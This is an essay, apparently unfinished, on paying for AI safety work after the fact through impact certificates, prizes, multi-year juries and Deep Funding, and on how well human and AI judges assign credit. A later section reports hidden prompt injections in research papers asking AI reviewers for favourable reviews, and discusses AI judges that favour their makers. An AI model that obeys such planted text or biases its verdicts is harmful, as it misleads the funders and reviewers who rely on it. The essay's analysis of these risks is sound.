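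Investors may know the field, or the founder, better than a foundation does. They risk their own money predicting which projects will succeed, and the foundation only has to recognise success afterwards, which Alexander thinks is much easier. It is obvious now, for example, that penicillin worked and flying cars didn't. The team behind Impact Markets, a website for trading certificates, argued that a funder who expects one project in ten to succeed would have only a tenth of the work.

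Alexander concedes that prevention is harder to price. If someone lobbies for protection against pandemics and the next pandemic "quietly fails to happen", a buyer has no obvious way to count the lives saved.

It is also unclear what the buyer owns. A certificate can transfer the money due for curing malaria, and perhaps the right to claim to have paid for the cure, but buying it would not qualify someone to head Harvard's biology department. The scientist keeps whatever they deserve for their skill and effort. One option Alexander considers is to sell only the credit for funding a project and leave the credit for the work with the people who did it.

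### What should the buyer pay?

The foundation in the malaria example pays $5 million for $5 million of benefit, so it gains nothing. A $1 million grant would have bought the same benefit. When Manifund, a nonprofit that runs a funding website, announced a certificate market in 2024, a reader made this objection with smaller numbers. Suppose a project costs $1 and is worth $10 to a funder. A grant leaves the funder $9 better off, but if the funder later buys the certificate at full value, the $9 goes to whichever investor spotted the project first.

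The buyers in that market, which was part of the 2024 round of ACX Grants, had agreed to a lower price. They would pay what they would have granted in advance, divided by the probability of success. Suppose that a fund would give $20,000 to a proposed AI safety conference with a 50% chance of going well. If an investor pays for the conference and it does go well, the fund buys the certificate for

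$20,000 / 0.5 = $40,000.

If the conference goes badly, the fund pays nothing. Its average payment is $20,000, the same as the grant. If a successful conference is worth $100,000 to the fund, its average benefit is $50,000 and its average net gain is $30,000 under either arrangement.

The rule works less well when the investor knows something the buyer doesn't, though such knowledge is the main reason to involve investors. The same reader imagined a project that costs $10 and that a funder gives a 1% chance of producing $100 of value. The funder values it at $1 and refuses a grant. An investor with better information pays for it, and it succeeds. Since the grant would have been zero, the rule gives a price of zero. If the funder instead divides the project's cost by its own 1% estimate, it owes $1,000 for something worth $100.

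A funder and an investor can bargain over the price of past impact if both know their success rates. Alexander supposes that a quarter of malaria projects succeed, so a foundation choosing for itself spends $4 million on four projects to get one success. An investor who is right half the time spends $2 million for one success. Any price between $2 million and $4 million leaves both better off. But nobody has a success rate for averting catastrophes, so a buyer of safety work can't calculate the most it should pay.

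### Small trials, small sums

In 2015, Paul Christiano and Katja Grace offered to buy certificates for finished work, in *$10k of experimental EA funding*. They bought in rounds. *Impact purchase first round results* describes eight submissions, including research, translation and party planning, and stresses how rough the evaluations were. Christiano and Grace bought a certificate for half of Ben Kuhn's review of research on donation matching, and estimated that an equally good investigation would cost about $1,200. In *Explaining impact purchases*, Kuhn told readers to think of the review as only half as good a deed as it was before the sale.

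A third party later bought 9.9% of the credit for organising some parties, paying $300 to Christiano and Grace and $700 to the organiser. According to *Impact purchase round 3*, this valued the parties at around $10,000, a somewhat lower price than Christiano and Grace had paid. In the same round, evaluators disagreed sharply over a chapter of a doctoral thesis. All of these buyers had to guess what the work was worth, even though it was already finished.

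In 2023, investors put $33,220 into 18 projects related to forecasting. ACX and Manifold, a prediction market company, had promised at least $20,000 for successful ones. Alexander reports in *Impact market mini grants results* (2023) that five judges valued each project about six months later, and the organisers offered the median valuation. These offers totalled $21,125, and only one project made money for its investor. The organisers thought the valuations were too harsh on two projects they liked and raised those offers, which brought the total to $31,125 and the number of profitable projects to three.

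The market's most successful project was a course on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland. The founder had sold all of it to one investor for $300, and so was owed nothing when the judges valued it at $7,500. Alexander roughly calculated that if the course ran for three years, it might produce nine committed members of the movement, about half of whom would have joined anyway, and that the good done by one or two of the others might be worth $100,000. Alexander distrusted this result because it would make teaching look vastly better than every other kind of project. The course's valuation therefore depended on a forecast of what students would do with their lives and a guess about how many would have joined the movement anyway.

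Investors and judges also wanted different things. The best-funded project, a subsidy for real-money prediction markets, attracted $8,000 although the judges saw little value in it. Nobody invested in a news site built on prediction markets, because its founder valued it at $20,000. The founder built it anyway, and the organisers put its value at $6,000. Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10.

In a more ambitious round in 2024, ACX made direct grants of $1.35 million to 33 projects and let the rejected applicants sell certificates. Five funds, including two that support AI safety work, agreed to consider buying the certificates a year later. Investors, who could use any profits only for charity, funded 12 projects with about $50,000, at a combined valuation of about $200,000. They were slow to come forward, so Manifund gave 24 volunteers $500 each of a donor's money to invest. One volunteer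 received an extra $5,000, and together the volunteers helped to allocate about $17,000. The funds were due to value the finished projects in 2025.

In a smaller scheme that ended in February 2024, Manifund paid $16,000 to 12 projects for Manifold's users. The best of them had attracted no investors, so an ordinary prize would apparently have worked as well. That spring, Manifund said it had not yet found a use for certificates that led to better funding decisions.

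Others struggled to find buyers. The Impact Markets team renamed its project AI Safety Impact Markets and tried for about two years to set up payments that would depend on humanity's survival. The idea interested some people who distributed grants for FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange with a large charitable fund. After FTX collapsed in late 2022, the team found nobody willing to commit money.

Optimism, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, pays for past work that has helped the network, so it has a direct interest in the results. In its early rounds, selected members voted on individual projects. In a 2024 round, they voted on how much weight to give different measures of use. This is possible because Optimism can count its transactions, but a catastrophe that did not happen leaves nothing comparable to count.

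One of Manifund's founders concluded in *What happened to impact markets* (2026) that small trials "didn't pan out" because skilled investors are scarce and the arrangements aren't worth the trouble for such small sums. The founder still thinks certificates could work at a larger scale, but suggests that many charitable projects could register as ordinary companies instead. Early funders would buy shares, and large funders would pay the company a prize for good work. Shares are a more familiar legal instrument than certificates, but using them would not make anyone better at valuing the work.

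### Payouts stop at zero

An investor in certificates can lose the purchase price and nothing more. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, argued that this rewards dangerous gambles. Suppose that a project is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 20 units of harm. Its expected value is

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5.

But nobody can make the investor pay for the harm, so the certificate is worth

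0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

Investors will pay up to 5 for a project's certificate even if they all agree that the project makes the world worse on average. Ordinary grants carry a similar risk, since a single overoptimistic funder can support a bad idea. With certificates, nobody has to be overoptimistic, because the project needs only a chance of turning out well. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt were most worried about work on existential risk, where a well-meant project can spread dangerous information or speed up a race between AI companies.

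The simplest remedy is for buyers to value a project at what it achieved or at its expected value when it began, whichever is lower. They would then pay nothing for the gamble above, even if it had succeeded. But buyers would have to ignore the result they have just seen, and people rate decisions more highly when they turn out well. A buyer who remembers the 50% chance of success as more than 67% will think the project was worth doing. A single buyer who doesn't follow the rule can also defeat it, because a certificate is worth whatever the most generous buyer will pay. The rule also requires buyers to estimate the original odds, which is the kind of forecasting that certificates were supposed to make unnecessary.

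Readers of the objection proposed making founders put down a deposit that they would lose if the project did harm. In the example, a deposit of 10 reduces the investor's expected profit to zero, and a deposit of 20 reduces it to −5, the project's true value. The founder could instead buy insurance against the damage. An insurer would charge at least 10 to cover an even chance of losing 20. That is twice what the certificate is worth, so the project would not go ahead. Both ideas work for moderate harms, but no founder could put down a deposit as large as the damage from a global catastrophe, no insurer could pay for it, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to collect.

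Betting against the certificate doesn't help. If a harmful project has a 10% chance of ending well, in which case its certificate will sell for $1 million, the certificate is worth $100,000 today. Anyone who bets that it is worth less will lose money on average.

The Impact Markets team answered that prize contests have always had the same asymmetry and do not routinely cause disasters. It was ready to remove suspicious certificates, cap their value and limit resale. A critic replied that people usually can't tell good existential-risk projects from bad ones, even afterwards, citing the founding of OpenAI as an example. The disputes over human feedback and over Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI support this objection, which matters because a curator has to identify harmful projects in order to remove them.

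*Retrospective Impact Funding*, written for Hypercerts, a project that records certificates on a blockchain, accepts the objection and advises against retroactive funding wherever significant harm is possible. It gives the same advice where nobody expects to learn more about a project's impact over time. Much of AI safety seems to fall under both exclusions.

### Waiting for a result that never shows

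Suppose a funder would pay $100 million to avert a catastrophe, and work to prevent it cuts the risk from 10% to 4%. Before the work starts, the six-point reduction is worth $6 million. If the funder waits until the century has ended safely and has learned nothing else, the chance that the work averted a catastrophe is 6.25%, so the fair price is $6.25 million. The funder has a 96% chance of paying this, so the expected payment is still $6 million.

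The wait has raised the price by about 4%. To calculate that price, the funder still has to estimate the risk with and without the work, as a grantmaker would have at the start. Waiting helps only if it brings better evidence. If historians could establish which worlds the work had saved, the funder would pay $100 million in six worlds and nothing in the rest.

Sometimes even a project's visible results are little help in judging its impact. ACX paid for a survey on the ethics of deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines. The researchers published their paper and Alexander liked it, but he wrote in *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (2025) that it was still hard to tell whether the paper would make such trials more likely.

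A buyer can also pay too early. One unfinished project in the 2023 trial was trying to build a much larger certificate market for investigative journalism in India. Four judges recommended fairly small sums and the fifth recommended $50,000, so the median was $1,000. Alexander admitted that the judges had ended up predicting how the project would turn out. The founder and main investor could take the $1,000 or wait. If they waited, Alexander would pay up to $10,000 if the project succeeded and nothing if it failed.

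Survival is easy to check. The people behind AI Safety Impact Markets imagined paying out if humanity got through another year, or through a year with AI as capable as people. Suppose a funder promises $10 million to the researcher, the organisation and the funder of the original work if the century passes without the catastrophe. They would have a 90% chance of collecting it if they did nothing and a 96% chance if they did the work. Doing the work therefore raises their expected payment by only $600,000, and they could expect the other $9 million anyway. Someone whose work averts a single microdoom, a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, would raise it by $10. A survival condition can set the date of payment, but somebody still has to decide who contributed.

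Long waits are expensive too. An investor who could earn 10% a year elsewhere needs almost seven times the original stake after 20 years. A chain of buyers might shorten the wait. One could pay after a year and hope to sell to another after five, but each would have to guess how the next buyer will judge the impact.

Early donors could instead be rewarded when a larger funder arrives. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) applies this idea to Timaeus, an AI safety research group that raised about $600,000 in 2023, $143,000 of it through Manifund. In 2026 Timaeus merged into a new organisation called Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. If donations had worked like shares and Timaeus were credited with a fifth of that funding, the early donors' money would have grown 53-fold, and the $143,000 given through Manifund would be worth $7.6 million.

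The calculation ignores dilution by later investors. If each year's donors had taken 20% of the organisation, three further years of fundraising would have cut the return to about 27-fold. More importantly, Coefficient Giving's grant is a bet on what Resolution will do next, so early donors would be paid for predicting what a large funder will like. That is worth something, but it is not the same as reducing risk. A reader suggested a more modest version, in which a small funder who gives $50,000 gets only that sum back when a large funder starts giving. This would encourage small funders to move quickly, and nobody would have to put a price on impact.

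### Prizes for things people can check

In *AI safety prizes* (July 2026), Delaney argues that prizes suit problems where funders can describe a solution but can't predict who will find it. They work best when a solution is easy to verify and publicity does no harm. A badly written prize will attract people who satisfy the rules without solving the problem. Rivals may also hide useful results from one another, and talented people may not be able to afford years of unpaid work. Delaney suggests smaller prizes for partial results and some funding in advance.

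By these standards, prizes best suit devices for checking how companies use their computing power. One prize could reward equipment that lets a data centre run AI models but not train them. Prizes might also suit AI control, if researchers could set a test in which a weak model has to catch a stronger one misbehaving. Delaney doubts that anyone can specify a solution to the alignment problem in enough detail for a prize, and thinks policy work is probably too subjective.

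A prize for a working device avoids the problem of invisible success because judges can check that the device works. Whoever wrote the rules has already decided how much a working device would be worth, so the winner in effect receives ex ante credit at a fixed price. Delaney notes that a team can win for something it would have built anyway.

Delaney also argues that philanthropists whose investments are growing fast should pay later, which could more than double what their money buys. A reader objected that this works only if the funder's investments grow faster than the prize seeker's. If everyone can double their money in a year, a prize of £2 million next year is worth no more to the prize seeker than £1 million today. Delaney agreed in principle but expected rich philanthropists to get much better returns than the people they fund.

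A commenter on the forum copy of *AI safety prizes* thought that funders overrate the size of the prize pot and underrate the work of finding entrants. The commenter liked the idea of a Nobel prize for AI safety, with prestige as the main reward and a trusted panel choosing the year's best technical research, policy work and so on. Such a panel could recognise work that nobody had written rules for, but it would have to judge each year's work almost immediately.

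### Ten juries for every year

Another reader of Delaney's essay proposed the Rolling Hindsight prize, which would spread the judgement over time. One year after each year's work, a jury would award $10 million to whoever had done most to make things go well, or split it between several projects. A new jury would judge the same year's work again each year until ten juries had judged it. The plan covers ten years of work, starting in 2027, so its 100 awards would cost $1 billion in total. Payments would begin at $10 million in the second year, peak at $100 million in the eleventh and end in the twentieth.

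The early awards would give people money and encouragement while they still needed it, and the later ones would let juries consider new evidence. Suppose a project looks like the best of its year until the fifth jury learns that it did serious harm. It would keep the $40 million it had already received but not receive the other $60 million. With a single early award, it would have received the full $100 million despite the harm. The plan therefore reduces the incentive to gamble but doesn't remove it, because no jury could take back what earlier ones had paid.

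How much later juries would add depends on what new evidence emerges. Ten years without a catastrophe are weak evidence of whether the danger was ever real. They are better evidence of whether someone else would have found the fix, because a rival may publish the same one six months after the winner, or nobody may publish it at all. Side effects may also become visible, and witnesses may start to talk. But the ten juries would not be independent, because each would know how the earlier ones had voted, and a team that had already won three times would have the money and fame to make its case to the fourth.

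Delaney liked the proposal but would rather wait longer and have superintelligent AI systems award the money once it is clear how things have gone. Delaney also pointed out that such a prize gives no guidance on what to work on. The reader had partly anticipated this objection and thought the whole difficulty was choosing the juries and getting them to explain what they would count as making things go well. The published opinions of well-known jurors might be explanation enough, but researchers could then tailor their work to those opinions, including the mistaken ones.

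## Can human juries or AI systems judge who contributed?

The value of a prize for past safety work depends on how well its judges decide. The Rolling Hindsight prize would need a hundred jury verdicts, while Delaney would rather let future AI systems decide. Scientists routinely judge one another's work, and a few conferences have tested whether a second committee would choose the same papers as the first.

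### Two committees, one pile of papers

In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the programme of the machine learning conference NeurIPS, had two independent committees review the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, or 26%. That sounds tolerable, but the conference accepted only about 22.5% of papers, so even two lotteries with that acceptance rate would have agreed on most of them. They would have disagreed on

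2 × 0.225 × 0.775 = 0.35, or 35%.

The reviewers did only slightly better than a lottery. Each committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23% of them. The organisers estimated that a fresh set of reviewers would have replaced about half of the accepted papers.

Cortes and Lawrence later looked up how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with better review scores tended to have more citations. Among accepted papers, scores and citations were unrelated. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a crude measure of value, but the finding is still discouraging for a prize jury, which has to choose the best from mostly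 respectable projects.

### Judging the danger afterwards

Unlike conference reviewers, a jury for past impact knows how the work turned out, and that knowledge changes what people think was foreseeable. In 1995 Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked one group of people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% said yes. They gave another group the same facts, added that the city had gone without the precaution and a flood had followed, and asked whether the city had been negligent. In that group 57% said yes, although negligence depends on what the city could have known beforehand.

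Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. It can add to outcome bias, which affects people even when they know what the odds were.

Jurors judging an averted catastrophe know that it didn't happen, so hindsight would presumably make the danger look smaller than it did at the time. Suppose they would have put the baseline risk at 10% in advance, and they agree that the work removed 60% of whatever risk there was. If a calm century leads them to remember the baseline risk as 5%, the ex ante credit falls from six percentage points to three. The calm is almost no evidence for the lower estimate, because its probability was 96% if the baseline risk was 10% and 98% if it was 5%.

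An organiser can hide a small project's result from jurors by giving them only documents from before the work began. But jurors who award a prize for preventing human extinction will always know that humanity survived.

### Credit that flows through a graph

Deep Funding attempts to divide money among thousands of contributors with the help of a small jury. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed it for the open-source software that Ethereum depends on. As Gitcoin's *Deep Funding (AI-PGF)* (2026) explains, jurors and models estimate only how much of the credit for one project belongs to another, so nobody has to decide how much a project has done for humanity.

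The organisers draw a graph with lines from Ethereum to its main projects, and from each project to the other software it uses. Each line's weight is a share of credit, and the weights of the lines leaving any point add up to one. Each project also has an originality score, the share of credit it keeps for its own work. In *Deep Funding*, Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta suggest 0.2 for the Brave browser, which is a modified copy of Chromium, and 0.8 for Solidity, a programming language designed to rely on little other software.

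Jurors see two projects at a time, pick the more valuable one and say how many times more valuable it is. AI models propose a weight for every line in the graph, and the models that best match the jurors' answers on a sample of lines set the final weights for all of them. The models' builders do not know which lines the jurors will check, so they have to take care with every one. In a later version, traders bet on what the jurors would say, and the market prices become the weights.

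A small example shows the arithmetic. A funder wants to divide $100,000 among projects A, B and C. The jurors say that A is three times as valuable as B, B is twice as valuable as C, and A is twice as valuable as C. These answers conflict, since the first two imply that A is six times as valuable as C. One standard compromise, least squares on the logarithms of the ratios, gives each of the three projects a score equal to the cube root of the product of its two ratios:

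- A: ∛(3 × 2) = 1.82
- B: ∛(1/3 × 2) = 0.87
- C: ∛(1/2 × 1/2) = 0.63

The scores add up to 3.32, so A gets 54.7% of the money, B 26.3% and C 19%. Suppose A has an originality score of 0.8, so it keeps 80% of its share and passes the rest to two software libraries, three-quarters to D and a quarter to E. B has a score of 0.5 and relies only on D, while C relies on nothing.

| Project | Receives | Keeps | Passes to D | Passes to E |
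|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $54,700 | $43,760 | $8,205 | $2,735 |
| B | $26,300 | $13,150 | $13,150 | $0 |
| C | $19,000 | $19,000 | $0 | $0 |

D ends up with $21,355, more than B or C keeps, although no juror compared D with either of them. This makes the method attractive for any field where important early work lies several steps behind the famous results.

However, one careless answer can badly distort the split. If the juror who compared A with B had said A was worth 999 times as much instead of three times, A would get 94% of the money, C 5% and B 1%. B would then get less than C, even though a juror judged B to be worth twice as much. The organisers reduce this problem by using a formula called Huber loss, which gives less weight to extreme answers.

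### How the jurors behaved

Buterin gave $250,000 for the first round, of which $170,000 was for the software projects and the rest for the people who built models. The jury began work in December 2024. The second round has $350,000 to distribute and is part of the 24th series of grants from Gitcoin, an organisation that funds open-source software.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Main projects | 45 | 98 |
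| Jurors | about 45 | about 50, of whom about 20 finished |
| Jury answers | about 650–700 | about 500 |
| Money for software | $170,000 | $350,000 |

Jurors often disagreed about which of two main projects was more valuable. *deepfunding jury analysis* (kronosapiens, 2025) examined 611 early votes by 51 people. When exactly two jurors had compared the same pair of main projects, they chose the same one 63% of the time. They agreed 89% of the time on pairs drawn from the more varied software that those projects use.

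Coin flips would agree 50% of the time. If every pair has a right answer and jurors make independent mistakes, we would expect 63% agreement from jurors who are right about three times in four, and 89% from jurors who are right 94% of the time. But the 63% comes from only 60 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 75%, and the 89% comes from only 28. As with the conference papers, jurors could separate the important from the trivial much more easily than they could rank the important.

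The same analysis found little sign that jurors who thought for longer judged better, and suggested asking them to make more decisions, faster. But nobody knew which verdicts were correct, so the analysis could compare thinking times only with the verdicts themselves.

Jurors were worse at saying how much more valuable a project was. Allan Niemerg, who built the jury software for the second round, reported in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that the median juror in the first round had called the better project five times as valuable as the other. The weights that best fitted all the answers implied a median ratio of only 1.8. One juror rated Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it, and Solidity's share came to about a quarter of all the funding. The software never showed jurors how their answers would affect the funding, so the juror may not have intended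 this.

With so few votes, individual jurors could greatly affect the results. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, Gasquez studied 407 of the first round's comparisons and found that 78.5% of the pairs had only one juror's judgement. Removing the most influential juror, who had made 17 comparisons, changed the projects' weights by an average of 34%. Removing the next most influential changed them by 5%. The formula also affected the weights. In the pilot, according to Gasquez's notes on *Deep Funding*, it gave the collection of proposals for changing Ethereum a weight of 30%, more than jurors thought reasonable.

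### Who will serve on the jury?

For the second round, Niemerg gave jurors short AI-written descriptions of each project, which they liked, and let them skip pairs they knew nothing about. There were still too few jurors. Buterin publicised the new website, but only about 20 people completed the task, which was unpaid. Most of the answers came from people the organisers had contacted personally, and the best ones came from sessions in which an organiser talked through the questions with a programmer.

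Niemerg suggested funding a project only if someone from it serves as a juror. This would bring in people who know the software well, but it would also fill the jury with people who have a stake in the result. The organisers also had conflicts of interest. According to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, they added the software that runs Deep Funding to the list of projects eligible for money, and all three people who decide which jury answers count were helping to run the round.

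Betting is supposed to protect the second round from manipulation. A project that buys its own shares to raise its weight will lose money if the jury later gives it a lower weight, and honest traders can profit by betting against it. This protection works only if the traders have enough money at stake. When the organisers reported on the round's progress, model builders had placed about $1,500 in trades. Each extra percentage point of weight is worth $3,500 to a project, so a project might accept a loss on its bets. Gasquez raised the same worry and noted that the temptation may be greatest just before the market closes.

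The difficulties would be worse in AI safety. Software comes with a list of the other software it uses, but the organisers still found these lists hard to clean up, and maintainers complained of missing and irrelevant entries. AI safety research has no such list, and the closest substitute, citations, omits conversations, training programmes and political work. Gitcoin acknowledges that Deep Funding is already likely to undervalue teaching, community organising and other contributions that do not appear in code.

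### Can AI models predict a jury?

AI models did well in the first round. Gasquez asked nine language models to compare the 45 projects in pairs and gave them tools to search the web and look at the code. The weights derived from their 612 comparisons led the public rankings for most of the contest, although the models had not seen any jury votes. Adding the jurors' votes did not improve the score.

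This result is less impressive because the competition was weak. According to Gasquez, anyone who simply calculated the weights that best fitted the published votes would have placed in the top three. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, duemelin made such a calculation and deliberately used no information about the software. A more elaborate entry, built on a neural network, reached the top ten in the provisional rankings but earned no points on the hidden votes that decided the final result, because it had fitted quirks in the votes it was given.

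In one of the second round's contests, models had to divide the credit for each of 83 projects among the software that project uses, which required 3,677 weights in all. The public rankings depended on only three of these projects, and the organisers released the jury's answers for those three shortly before the contest closed. An entrant called Ash then told a language model that three pieces of software should each get about 20% of the credit for one project, as the jury had decided, and the model gave them 20% each.

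A model's score in this contest is the sum of the differences between its weights and the jury's for each project, averaged over the three projects. Every excess payment to one piece of software is a shortfall for another, so half the score is the fraction of the money that the model would have sent to the wrong place. Before using the answers in this way, Ash had a score of 0.36, or 18% of the money misdirected. Afterwards it was 0.075, or about 4%, though a low score on those three projects is little evidence of how accurate the weights are for the other 80.

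AI also influenced the jury's answers. Project maintainers saw a table of weights already filled in by an AI system and changed the ones they disagreed with, typically four to seven out of as many as 70. Anas, in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, assumed that most jurors would edit only a few numbers and based an entry mainly on the AI's weights. In another entrant's model, the AI's ranking of each piece of software was by far the most useful input. On the three projects with known answers, the AI's original weights would have misdirected about 17% of the money, so the maintainers had made real corrections. But the contest still partly rewarded entrants for predicting the output of another AI system.

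Jurors who compared the main projects also saw an AI model's recommended answer, intended as a reference point. Niemerg based this recommendation on weights that Gasquez had produced as a contestant. If the recommendation influences jurors, their answers will match those of AI models partly for that reason. Hiding it until the juror has answered would reduce this bias, though jurors would lose some help.

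### A test with a known answer

A few studies test AI models against results instead of opinions. In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave models pairs of AI research ideas that researchers had already tried, and asked which would perform better on a set of standard tests. A model that the team had trained for the task, and that could look up earlier papers, was right 77% of the time. On questions about language processing, it scored 64%, while human experts scored 49%, no better than chance. Leading general-purpose models of the time also did no better than chance.

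That is better evidence of skill than agreement with a jury, and more recent models should do better still. But predicting which method will win on a benchmark only shows some knowledge of what works. It doesn't show that a model can judge whether anyone needed the method, whether a rival would have found it, or whether the method made a dangerous system safer.

Forecasting where people will send money is a different skill from judging who contributed. In a 2025 contest described in Gitcoin's *gg23 predictive funding challenge retrospective*, the best of 11 models predicted the allocations in a funding round with an error of 0.016, compared with about 0.04 for random guesses. Such a model could help a funder notice suspicious results, but if donors overrate popular projects, an accurate forecast will reproduce that bias.

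### What sways an AI judge

AI judges have weaknesses that an organiser can measure. In the best-known test, from 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues asked models to choose the better of two chatbot answers. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, agreed with human judges 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. But when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude did so in 24%.

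Zheng's team also padded answers with lists that repeated the same points in different words. Two of the three models they tested preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, while GPT-4, the third, did so 9% of the time. GPT-4 also seemed to favour its own answers, giving them a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude gave its own a win rate 25% higher. The researchers had too little data to be sure this was favouritism, since a model may write in the style it rates highly.

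Today's models are far more capable, and these exact figures no longer apply, but Niemerg met a similar problem while building the second round's jury software. Language models imitating individual jurors tended to choose whichever project appeared first, and often gave a round number such as five for the ratio. An organiser can ask a judge each question twice, with the order reversed, and discard any verdict that changes. Niemerg instead gave the model an answer calculated from existing weights and told it to disagree less than 10% of the time. This reduced the bias, but the model then contributed little independent judgement.

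Famous names affect both human and AI judges. In a 2022 study, Jürgen Huber and colleagues sent reviewers the same finance paper, written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known researcher. When reviewers saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection. That rose to 48% when they saw no name and 65% when they saw only the little-known researcher's. In 2025, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that a language model assessing economics papers also favoured famous economists and prestigious institutions. An organiser can remove the names, but a model that has read most of the published research may recognise the work anyway.

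Counting citations would not remove this deference, because famous researchers are cited more. Citation counts may also differ from expert opinion. Anas ranked the 98 main Ethereum projects with PageRank, which works much like a weighted citation count and scores a project highly if many important projects depend on it. The ranking's correlation with the jury's was slightly negative (−0.13). Jurors gave the highest marks to the programs that run Ethereum and the documents that specify it, which other software seldom lists as dependencies. A citation count could similarly miss a safety standard that every company follows but no paper cites.

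Contributors can also try to manipulate the judge. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers containing instructions to AI reviewers, hidden in text that human readers would not notice. Most asked for a favourable review. Rui Ye and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that manipulating 5% of a conference's reviews in this way could push 12% of papers out of the top 30%. Organisers can defend against hidden text by giving the judge only what a human reader would see. It is harder to defend against visible text that contributors have polished until the judge rates it highly, and a large prize would justify spending a lot on polishing.

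### When the judge's maker is a contestant

A prize for AI safety would face an unusual conflict of interest, because the companies that make the best AI judges also do much of the work those judges would assess. If Anthropic's model had to divide credit between Anthropic's research and a rival's, it might favour Anthropic even if the company had never told it to. The model may have learned about the research from Anthropic's own papers and announcements, and its training may have given it the company's view of which risks matter most.

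An outsider would find it hard to detect a model's bias toward its maker. If the model gives the company 60% of the credit, the company may have done 60% of the work. A rival's model would provide a second opinion from an equally interested party. If that model puts the company's share at 40%, the difference suggests that at least one model is biased, but the average is no more reliable than either figure unless the two biases happen to cancel.

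Using many models, as Gasquez did, reduces the influence of one company's quirks but not of views that the companies share. All of the companies might prefer a history in which careful developers made AI safe to one in which regulators or outside critics forced developers to do so. Their models were also trained on many of the same documents, so nine models that agree aren't nine independent sources, just as nine books repeating one senator's story wouldn't be.

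A funder could reduce the conflict of interest by using a model that no contestant built, or by having people with no stake check a random sample of the verdicts. But those people would be a human jury too, and intellectual fashions and friendships could influence their judgments.

### No answer key

Yeung and colleagues distinguish a project's true weight, which they say cannot be measured in practice, from a jury's estimate of it. The estimate differs from the true weight by random noise and by bias, which is a tendency to err in the same direction.

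Adding jurors reduces the random variation in a jury's estimate but not the bias the jurors share. Suppose that a project deserves 10% of the credit, that jurors overrate it by 15 percentage points on average, and that their answers vary around that average with a standard deviation of 20 points. The jury's average estimate will typically fall between 15% and 35% with four jurors, and between 23% and 27% with 100. The larger jury is more consistent, but its estimate still centers on 25%, two and a half times what the project deserves. An AI model that perfectly reproduces this verdict will cost less than the jury but make the same error.

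Yeung and colleagues hope that a market can do better than its jury. Traders who know a project's true weight but not the direction of the jurors' bias should bet on the true weight, so the organisers could keep the jurors' names secret. But hiding the names doesn't hide a bias that most potential jurors share, and anyone can study the published votes from earlier rounds. Traders who notice that juries overrate famous projects will make money by overrating them too.

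The contests also reward models for mimicking the jury. One entrant in the first round used extra data to try to improve on the jury's judgement, and a reviewer of the entries complained that this missed the purpose of the contest. The reviewer was right about the rules, because a model more accurate than the jury would have lost points wherever the two differed.

Deep Funding also assumes there is some credit to divide. Its weights cannot be negative and always add up to one, so a jury asked to split the credit for preventing an AI catastrophe would hand out all of it even if there had never been any danger. A project that made the catastrophe more likely could not get a negative share. The method covers only each contributor's share, so someone else would have to estimate the baseline risk and how much all the work together reduced it.

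Other kinds of judge sometimes find out that they were wrong. Weather forecasters see the next day whether it rained, and courts occasionally learn from DNA evidence that a jury convicted the wrong person. Gasquez complains that Deep Funding has no such check, even for software that people use every day, and asks for predictions that could prove it wrong. Ethereum's organisers could create such a check, for example by recording what breaks when a project shuts down. A similar test for an averted catastrophe would require removing the safety work and risking the catastrophe itself.

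Organisers can still test judges on related questions that do have answers. They could describe a research field as it stood in 2020 and ask whether a second team was about to publish the same discovery, or describe a safeguard and ask how often a model misbehaved without it. For an AI judge, the answers would have to be unpublished or date from after its training, since it might otherwise have memorised them. A judge who fails such tests should not divide a prize. But two judges could pass them all and still disagree on the baseline risk, with one putting it at 10% and the other at 80%, and a century without the catastrophe would not show which was right.

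## Would a civilisation that survived reward those who helped?

A civilisation with much better tools might find it easier to settle disputes that no jury can settle today, such as whether the baseline risk was 10% or 80%. Delaney was counting on this when suggesting that superintelligent AI systems award the prize money. Some people expect rewards even without a prize, because they think survivors will want to repay those who helped.

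Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, raised the question on LessWrong while wondering how to plan for retirement if advanced AI ends property rights. One idea was for people to make their impact easy for future humans and AIs to see. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that this wasn't much of a worry, because a superintelligent humanity would be very good at working out what people did and whether it helped. Habryka expected to spend some of his own future resources on incentives for people in the past, and guessed that many others would too. He saw about a 70% chance that future civilisations would spend a decent amount this way, if humanity comes through the arrival of superintelligence well.

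Kwa was pessimistic, partly because of historical precedent, and posted a list of examples written by the AI model Claude. Societies honour scientific pioneers with statues and named prizes but don't pay their descendants. Thomas Jefferson died in debt. Reparations have gone to victims of injustice, not to heroes, and only after long political struggles. The Future of Life Award did reach Arkhipov's family, but 55 years after the B-59 incident. Another participant pointed to the long tradition of giving victorious commanders wealth and titles. But everyone can see when an army has won a battle, and it is usually obvious who commanded it.

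Habryka agreed that money is a rarer reward than honours, but thought that how people award status was the better guide to what a very rich civilisation would do. Medals are common partly because they cost so little, and a civilisation that owns billions of galaxies may give one away as easily as we give a medal.

### Forty galaxies per microdoom

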